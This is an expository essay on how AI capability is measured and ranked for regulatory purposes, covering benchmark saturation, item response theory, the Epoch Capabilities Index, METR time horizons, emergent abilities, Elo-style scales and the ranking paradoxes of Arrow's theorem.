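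Gains on a benchmark are also hard to interpret when scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020 that covers subjects from history to genetics, GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Guessing earns 25 per cent, and about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so the usable range runs from 25 to roughly 93. GPT-4.1's gain over GPT-4 was a third of GPT-3's gain over GPT-2, but GPT-4.1 had almost no room left to improve, so the smaller gain is not evidence that progress slowed.

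An average of several benchmark scores depends on which benchmarks evaluators include. Suppose model P scores 90 on an easy benchmark and 20 on a hard one, while Q scores 84 and 28. Q has the higher average, 56 to 55. If evaluators add a second easy benchmark, on which both models score as they did on the first, P leads by about 67 to 65. A fair average also requires every model to have taken every test. Models released years apart have rarely taken all the same tests, because developers stop reporting a benchmark once scores on it stop rising.

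### Fitting a hidden level of capability

Item response theory, which educational testers use in adaptive exams, estimates how informative each question is. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope a describes how sharply the question separates test-takers whose ability is just below its difficulty from those whose ability is just above it.

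Suppose a test has two questions with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5. One model solves only the questions with a slope of 2, and another solves only those with a slope of 0.5. Both score 50 per cent, but the first gets a higher ability estimate because, in this version, the estimate depends on the sum of the slopes of the questions solved (4 against 1). If all the slopes were equal, as in the Rasch model, two models with the same number of correct answers on the same test would get the same estimate.

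Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses their method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of model m, and D and α are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent and a model two units above it scores 88.

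Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, so that enough models would link the benchmarks. These links allow the method to compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The method estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. On the resulting scale, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

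Fitting whole benchmarks lets researchers use results whose individual answers are unpublished, but it only partly solves the composition problem. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit without changing any answers. Their estimates changed fairly little when they dropped benchmarks at random. Across 100 such selections, the median estimate of yearly improvement was 0.54 units, and 95 per cent of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

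### Where the size of a step comes from

The scores alone can't determine C, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. For example, a model with a capability of 2 has a predicted score of 73 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The prediction is the same if the capability is 4, the difficulty is 2 and the slope is 0.5.

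Ho and colleagues set the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scores about 2.7 on this scale but about 150 on Epoch AI's public index, which uses a different convention.

An interval scale allows only shifting and rescaling, so the index looks like one. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this appearance comes from the choice of curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, improving from 50 to 88 per cent takes 2 units of capability, and improving from 88 to 98 per cent takes another 1.9. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the second improvement would take only about a quarter as much capability as the first.

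Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, predicted scores about as well as the logistic curve. The line explained 86.8 per cent of the variance, and the logistic curve explained 86.4 per cent. The data therefore don't show which curve, and which set of step sizes, is right.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem on its own, because changing the curve alters the gaps between neighbouring models but leaves the long-run picture much the same. A bigger problem is that the method assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Suppose AI progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of capability than the last. Scores on each benchmark will still climb quickly. The fit can separate the slower progress from the narrower tests only because of the shared-shape assumption. Without it,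 evaluators get something like Mokken scaling, a social science method that recovers only an order.

This objection seems right, and it matters most for claims about acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that yearly progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the same detection method falsely detected it 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using the method only to flag cases for further investigation.

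Anthropic has an internal version of the index, the AECI, and its main published use is also to compare rates of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR used Anthropic's index to estimate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure in an earlier Anthropic document was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. The interval accounts for statistical noise, but not for how the estimate might change with a different curve or set of benchmarks. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

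### Human working time as a unit

METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, instead of estimating difficulty from the models' own scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It is not how long the model itself works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

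METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it uses expert estimates. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But since people's times fix the difficulties, nobody can shift or stretch the scale at will.

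The time horizon is a ratio scale for task length, but a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. The ratio between two horizons also depends on the success rate that evaluators choose. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons of 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50 per cent success. At 80 per cent success, the figures are 66 and 70 minutes. The later model's horizon is therefore about double the earlier one's at the lower success rate, but only about 6 per cent longer at the higher rate.

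The measure also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On average they are, but length only loosely predicts difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently affects which tasks it can do.

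For the strongest models, the estimates have been very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's tasks at that time took people 30 hours at most, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the data did little to limit how high its horizon could be. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

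METR (2026) examined how much its modelling choices affected its estimates. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changed most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10 per cent. The human times were also noisy. METR estimated that four-fifths of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length.

When METR edited its data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50 per cent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, so it fell to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without them, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter length. The horizon can therefore rank two models in the wrong order, which is more serious for a regulator than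 misstating the gap between them. METR found that using one slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks. A shared slope would also remove this problem, because extra successes could then only raise a model's horizon.

Changing the tasks can also alter old results. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. A change of unit would have changed all three by the same percentage, so a limit in hours, like one in benchmark points, has to include the version of the test.

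METR updated the measure again on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

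### The same models on two scales

Ho and colleagues also worked out how to convert their capability scores into time horizons. They fitted the conversion on about 60 per cent of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest. The formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

and the table applies it to three OpenAI models.

| | Capability score | Converted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
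| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |
| o1-mini's share of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 53% | 15% |

Both scales rank the models in the same order, but the relative gaps between models differ. If a rule allowed new models to go no more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, o1-mini would have exceeded the limit on the index but stayed well below it when measured in minutes.

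The two scales differ because a fixed step on the ECI multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor. A gain equal to the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 makes the horizon about 48 times as long, so a second gain of that size would take it from 3 hours to about 145. Lewis therefore describes the usual charts of the ECI and the time horizon as the same picture with a different vertical axis. The ECI chart shows a fairly straight line and the time horizon chart a steep upward curve, but neither represents capability more accurately.

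Lewis gives an example of what would follow if hours were literal amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6, three months later, had one of about 12 hours. The improvement in those three months would then exceed all previous progress in AI.

A regulator has to decide which differences matter. If the danger grows with the length of the project an AI system can complete, it makes sense to limit the increase in hours. If each doubling of that length is equally worrying, the index or the logarithm of the horizon is more suitable. A simple threshold avoids this choice, because a limit of 30 minutes and a limit of 2.16 on the index stop the same models, as long as the conversion holds.

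### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

A dispute about "emergent abilities" had already shown how much the scoring rule affects whether progress looks gradual or sudden. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that appear in larger language models but not in smaller ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. These sudden rises worried people who wanted to predict dangerous capabilities.

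In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. Suppose an answer has 10 digits and is scored as correct only if all of them are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6 per cent to 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 per cent.

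Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps largely turned into smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. By choosing similarly strict metrics, they also made abilities appear to emerge in image models that had shown no emergence before.

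Wei replied that the harsh metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that some abilities still appeared abruptly under continuous metrics, once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and others later found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the specific wrong options, as well as to the right one.

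So the 2023 argument explains many jumps but doesn't show that sudden changes in useful ability never happen. A steady rise in the accuracy of individual steps can still take a system quickly from failing nearly every long task to completing many of them. A regulator therefore has reason to use both kinds of metric, because partial credit can give early warning and full success shows whether the system can do what the rule covers.

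### Is one dimension enough?

A single index is easiest to defend when models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists found this pattern in human test results and summarised it with a general factor, the basis of IQ. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found strong positive correlations and a general factor, along with a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

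The ECI's predictions also support treating capability as a single dimension. Using one number per model, Ho and colleagues explained on average 71 per cent of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Their capability scores also explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

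*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a similar relationship in April 2026 to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos, before METR had published a figure. METR added Mythos to its page a month later and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the prediction was at the limit of what METR could check.

Other factor analyses find more than one dimension. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors explained the results better than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data as theirs, in which two components explained most of the variance. The first roughly matched their index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", because it combined strong coding with weaker vision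 and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

The errors in the ECI's predictions show the same specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the ECI predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

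The general factor can mislead because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. A dataset that spans several years will show strong correlations between test results, even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, less than half a year's progress. Among models that close together, differences in specialisation can easily outweigh differences in overall capability. The index is therefore least informative about these models, which are the ones a regulator would need to assess to enforce a limit on the most advanced systems.

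A general factor also doesn't show that capability is a quantity. It summarises which models tend to do better, and many different spacings between them would produce similar correlations. Lewis found that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so nearly all of the pattern would remain if the index only ranked the models.

### Rival theories of the same answers

The choice of a theory of capability can change scores even when the answers stay the same. Jo and Wilson tested this with seven open-source language models and eight tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, recommending films and naming a word that belongs to a category. They included reworded versions of the questions and analysed the results using four theories.

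Plain averages and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order, but with different gaps between scores. Item response theory separated some models that averages couldn't distinguish, and it needed fewer questions to do so. One of the Qwen models was equally accurate at naming words and detecting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was higher at naming words because those questions were harder.

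The other two theories described each model by its separate skills. In one, the researchers specified which skills each task required, and poor film recommendations counted as evidence of weak social reasoning. The other added world knowledge as an underlying skill, so a lack of knowledge about films could explain some of the failures. The same answers then gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

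A developer could take advantage of this. If a rule limits social reasoning over concerns about manipulation, a model might exceed the limit under the theory that its failures come from missing knowledge, but not under the other theory. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators state what a higher score should mean, justify the structure they assume, and check whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories. They don't claim that any one theory is correct for every purpose, since richer theories need more data or stronger assumptions.

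Some evaluators regard benchmarks mainly as engineering tools and think a simple average is good enough if it helps developers improve their systems. Jo and Wilson accept that use but want the assumptions stated, especially when people reuse the scores for other purposes, such as setting a legal limit.

### Do the tests measure the right thing?

A test has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. Lewis separates this from how well a score reflects performance on the kind of task in the test. A coding benchmark might measure very precisely how well models solve small, self-contained problems and still be a poor guide to how well they build software. A loose connection between the test and the job is often good enough for ranking models, since a model that does better on the test is probably better at the job, but comparing amounts of ability requires a much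 tighter connection.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many of the benchmarks in their index lack realism and that the selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also checked whether developers had inflated the index by training for popular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report than on others, equal to about eleven weeks of progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant, which is somewhat reassuring about the index as a whole but doesn't rule out training for particular tests.

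METR's time horizon has attracted similar criticism. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the "messier" half of the tasks, which were closer to real work. Witkin also objects that METR had only about three human times per task, mostly from people in its own professional network, and that it rewarded slowness by paying them by the hour. However, METR also paid bonuses for speed.

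If the people METR hired took twice as long as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but their growth rate would be correct. If that factor grew with the length of the task, the growth rate would be wrong too. Witkin's concern that models had seen public solutions applies less to most models, because METR found that their horizons barely changed when it removed the public tasks.

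The November 2026 update includes work that requires more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can check answers in coding and mathematics, which makes these tasks easy to score and also easy to improve on, because developers can train models on them intensively. Scores based on such tasks may therefore overstate progress elsewhere.

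Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. This is good evidence against treating the chart as a forecast for all work, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. METR itself expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A 40-hour limit would therefore mean very different things for self-contained programming and for running a research project, so a regulator would have to specify which kind of work it covers.

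## Can AI systems be ranked without being scored?

A regulator who only needs to know which of two models is more capable can use a ranking and ignore disputes about how far apart they are, as long as the ranking stays much the same when evaluators change the test. In image recognition, rankings have held up far better than scores under such changes.

### Rankings that survive a new test

Through the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the steps used to build the first. They drew photographs from the same website and period, and paid workers to check them under the same instructions. Accuracy on the new set fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equal to about five years of progress,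 but the order of the models barely changed.

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

A limit of 75 per cent would have caught at least 30 of these models on the old test and none on the new one. A ban on anything better than ResNet-152 would have caught 20 models on either test. The models that changed places near the top had scores within the margin of error of one another.

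For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 categories that ImageNet doesn't contain and filled them with web images selected by caption, without anyone checking the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new images. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both.

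The best design was also about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet, the oldest, on both datasets, which suggests that more than the order carried over. The order also held in Recht and colleagues' data, but the top model went from 1.47 times as accurate as AlexNet on the old test to 1.64 times on the new one. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science more through rankings than through scores.

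### Are language models as easy to rank?

*ImageNot* trained all nine of its model designs on the same images. But language models learn from different data, and some have been trained on tasks that closely resemble the test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of language model benchmarks, where 1 means both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. As with the general factor, part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages.

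In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested whether benchmarks rank models differently because the models have had unequal practice. They ran 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of model pairs, ignoring ties. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions for each benchmark before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88 per cent of model pairs, and τ increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

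Zhang and colleagues say that this procedure compares the models' potential rather than their performance as released. Potential matters to a regulator worried about what other people could turn a model into, but it is not a reliable guide to the product on sale. The method is also hard to apply to the models that matter most for regulation. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, some companies don't let outsiders train their models, and many benchmarks come without practice questions.

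The choice of practice questions matters too. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on several sets of reasoning problems, and its score on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. This brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together. Specially trained versions of a Qwen model had led the original by an average of 27 points, and the method nearly erased that lead, although a version trained on a stronger model's output stayed ahead. Whether those versions are "more capable" than the original therefore depends on whether both have had the same practice.

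Other results are mixed. *SHELF* (2026) ranked an initial group of models by how well they classified synthetic texts by subject. This ranking correlated at 0.88 and 0.78 with the models' rankings on two collections of real texts, and a larger group of 24 models also ranked similarly on all three sets of texts. But *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests should predict. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rewording the instructions changed the order of 15 models on a summarisation task (the average τ was 0.68). The strong and weak groups stayed the same, so the benchmark's developers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

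That seems like sound advice for regulators as well. A ranking can usually show that one model is a generation ahead of another, but often can't show which of this month's two best models is better. A stable ranking can also measure the wrong thing. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, points out that strong models do well on most tests, so two tests can agree closely even if one of them is a poor measure of what it is meant to test.

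### What goes wrong when rankings are combined

Suppose that three benchmarks each rank three models reliably, but disagree.

| | Programming | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

System A beats system B in programming and mathematics, and B beats system C in programming and biology. But C beats A in biology and mathematics, so ranking each pair by the majority of the three benchmarks puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

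A developer could exploit such a cycle. Suppose a rule bars any model that beats the most recently approved one on most benchmarks, and C is the latest to be approved. The rule bars B because it beats C, but allows A, which loses to C. Once A is approved, it becomes the reference, and the rule allows B too, because B loses to A.

Cycles also occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models on accuracy, speed and brevity. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They searched over combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. But fast models are often less accurate, so cycles are probably less common among benchmarks that all measure ability.

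In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method avoids every problem of this kind. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem is about methods that turn several rankings of three or more models into one consistent overall ranking. Arrow set four conditions:

- The method works for any combination of rankings.
- If every benchmark puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
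- No single benchmark settles every comparison regardless of the rest.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two, and not on which other models took part.

No method can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking when the pairwise results form a cycle. Many leaderboards instead use win rates, which count how often each model beats the others across all tasks. Win rates always produce a ranking, but they violate the last condition.

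*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models X, Y, Z from best to worst, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. If a model gets one win for each model it beats on each task, X and Y have 10 wins each and Z has 7. A fourth model then joins and loses to Y on all nine tasks and to X on six. Y now leads X by 19 wins to 16, although X and Y perform as they did before.

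Gordienko and colleagues ranked models on history questions by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt call benchmarks ordinal if they combine rankings and cardinal if they average scores. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to cardinal benchmarks, since adding a model can't change the average scores of the others. But an average gives more influence to tasks with widely spread scores. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones pulls all the scores on that task closer together without changing their order, so the task counts for less.

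They searched for the changes of this kind that would most disrupt each of seven cardinal benchmarks. They also measured each benchmark's diversity, which is how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for random rankings. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, the worst changes they found reversed the order of 12 per cent of model pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks range from common sense to mathematics and have a diversity of 0.82, the worst changes they found reversed 54 per cent.

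Researchers searched for the set of weaker models that would most disrupt the rankings when added to each of eleven ordinal benchmarks. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the number of places in the top group. More diverse benchmarks were less stable, with a correlation between diversity and instability of 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones.

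A regulator can have a stable ranking on a narrow set of tasks, or a broad one that depends heavily on how much each task counts. This trade-off makes sense, because if every task ranks the models in the same way, no change of weights can alter the result. It describes worst cases, so ordinary updates to a leaderboard should change the ranking less. But developers may look for worst cases, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses training on selected benchmarks as a way of manipulating the vote.

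One way around Arrow's theorem is to drop the condition that the method must work for any combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues use an old result about "single-peaked" rankings. Suppose evaluators can line up the models, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point on the line and falls the further a model is from that point in either direction. The fastest models might be at the small end, the most accurate at the large end and the best value for money in the middle. Majority voting then never produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found that the rankings had this form in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. A regulator could run the same check before using a combined ranking.

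### From wins to numbers

Some leaderboards rank models by comparing them directly. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into a score for each model. Each vote shows only which of two answers a user preferred, but the scores also indicate how far apart the models are.

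The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to get them in 1927, as a way to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions follow a bell curve around an average. People will nearly always agree about two items that are far apart and often disagree about two that are close, so the amount of disagreement indicates the distance. In the simplest version of his law of comparative judgement,

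P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

where a and b are the average impressions, σ is the spread of each bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Chatbot leaderboards mostly use a similar model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, s, and

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Elo ratings, best known from chess, put these strengths on a logarithmic scale. If A leads B by d points, then

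P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 100 points, the leader should win about 64 per cent of contests, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of about 91 per cent.

Lewis notes that Bradley–Terry strengths form a true ratio scale of winning odds, since doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. In chess, being good and winning are nearly the same thing, so the scale is close to a scale of ability. In other activities, the two differ. A model that outscores another in 99.9 per cent of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but nobody would conclude that it is 1,000 times as good at coding. The odds also depend on how much luck is involved, so the better side wins more reliably in tennis than in football.

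### Does the quantity come from the noise?

Michell made a deeper objection in a 2004 reply to Borsboom and Mellenbergh. He was discussing item response theory, which uses much the same mathematics but has test-takers compete against questions instead of each other. If there were no random error, a person would always answer questions below their ability correctly and always fail those above it, so the results would show only an order. All the information about distances therefore comes from the assumed shape of the error, and if ability isn't a quantity, the model will make it look like one anyway.

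The same thing happens with chatbot votes. Suppose the leaderboard replaces each single vote with the majority vote of three independent voters, who each prefer the better model with the same probability as before. The models haven't changed, but a win rate of 64 per cent rises to 70 per cent, which raises a lead of 100 points to 151, and a lead of 400 points rises to 649. The larger lead was 4 times the smaller one and is now 4.3 times, so reducing the noise has changed the ratio between the leads, which a change of unit would not do. A rule capping the Elo gain between models would therefore have to specify how the voting works.

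Defenders of these models can reply that noise is often a legitimate source of information, but using it that way depends on knowing the shape of the noise independently. For example, a sensor that only reports whether a signal is above some level can't measure the strength of a steady signal. If engineers add random noise whose size and shape they know, the share of "above" readings shows how strong the signal is. Nobody has that independent knowledge of the noise in human preferences between chatbots.

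Evaluators can test the shape of the curve that converts win rates into distances between models. Suppose eleven models form a chain in which each beats the next 64 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the bottom model will beat the top one about once in 317 contests, while Thurstone's bell curve predicts about once in 6,000. With enough votes, evaluators can tell which curve fits better, or that neither fits, for example because the contests contain a cycle. If one curve keeps predicting new results across many pairs, the distances it gives are more than an arbitrary choice.

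But they measure only how decisively one model beats another under particular voting rules. To treat them as measuring an amount of capability, someone would have to show that equal steps in winning odds are equal steps in capability. Michell's objection still applies to anyone who simply assumes this.

### Models that are each better at something

For every pair of models, all of these methods either rank one above the other or rank them equal. A partial order instead ranks one model above another only if the first dominates the second, meaning that it does at least as well on every benchmark and better on at least one. In the earlier table of A, B and C, no model dominates any other. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies a similar idea to training algorithms, partly because different performance measures may have no common unit.

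Real models have uneven profiles, such as the one Burnham identified in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A model with that profile and a rival with the opposite one might be impossible to rank against each other. Adding benchmarks makes this more likely. If two models are equally likely to win each of ten independent benchmarks, the chance that either wins all ten is 1 in 512.

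The philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument suggests that two models may not be equally capable even when neither is more capable than the other. Suppose P is better at programming and Q at biology, and experts judge that neither is more capable overall. Now P gets slightly better at programming. If P and Q had been exactly equal, the improved P would have to be more capable than Q. But the experts may reasonably still say that neither is more capable. In that case, the original P was neither better than Q, nor worse, nor equal to it.

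Joseph Raz concluded that such options can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, through a fourth relation, parity. Applied here, her argument starts with a very poor biology model that is clearly worse than P. The model is then improved in small steps until it is as good as Q. Chang doubts that one small step could make two comparable things incomparable, so on her view P and Q must be comparable too. Critics answer that reasoning by small steps is unreliable, since it would also prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in these cases, so there is no definite answer about which option is better.

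Experts may also hesitate because they don't have enough evidence, which a regulator can check by running more tests. If more data settles the comparison, the problem was noise. If it only confirms that P leads in programming and Q in biology, someone has to decide how much each field matters, or write a rule that doesn't need an overall winner.

A rule based on a partial order has to specify how to treat pairs of models that the order leaves unranked. If a model is far better than the reference model at biology but slightly worse at programming, neither ranks above the other. A rule that no model may be more capable than the reference would allow this model, while a rule that every model must be at most as capable as the reference would forbid it. In a complete ranking, the two rules are equivalent.

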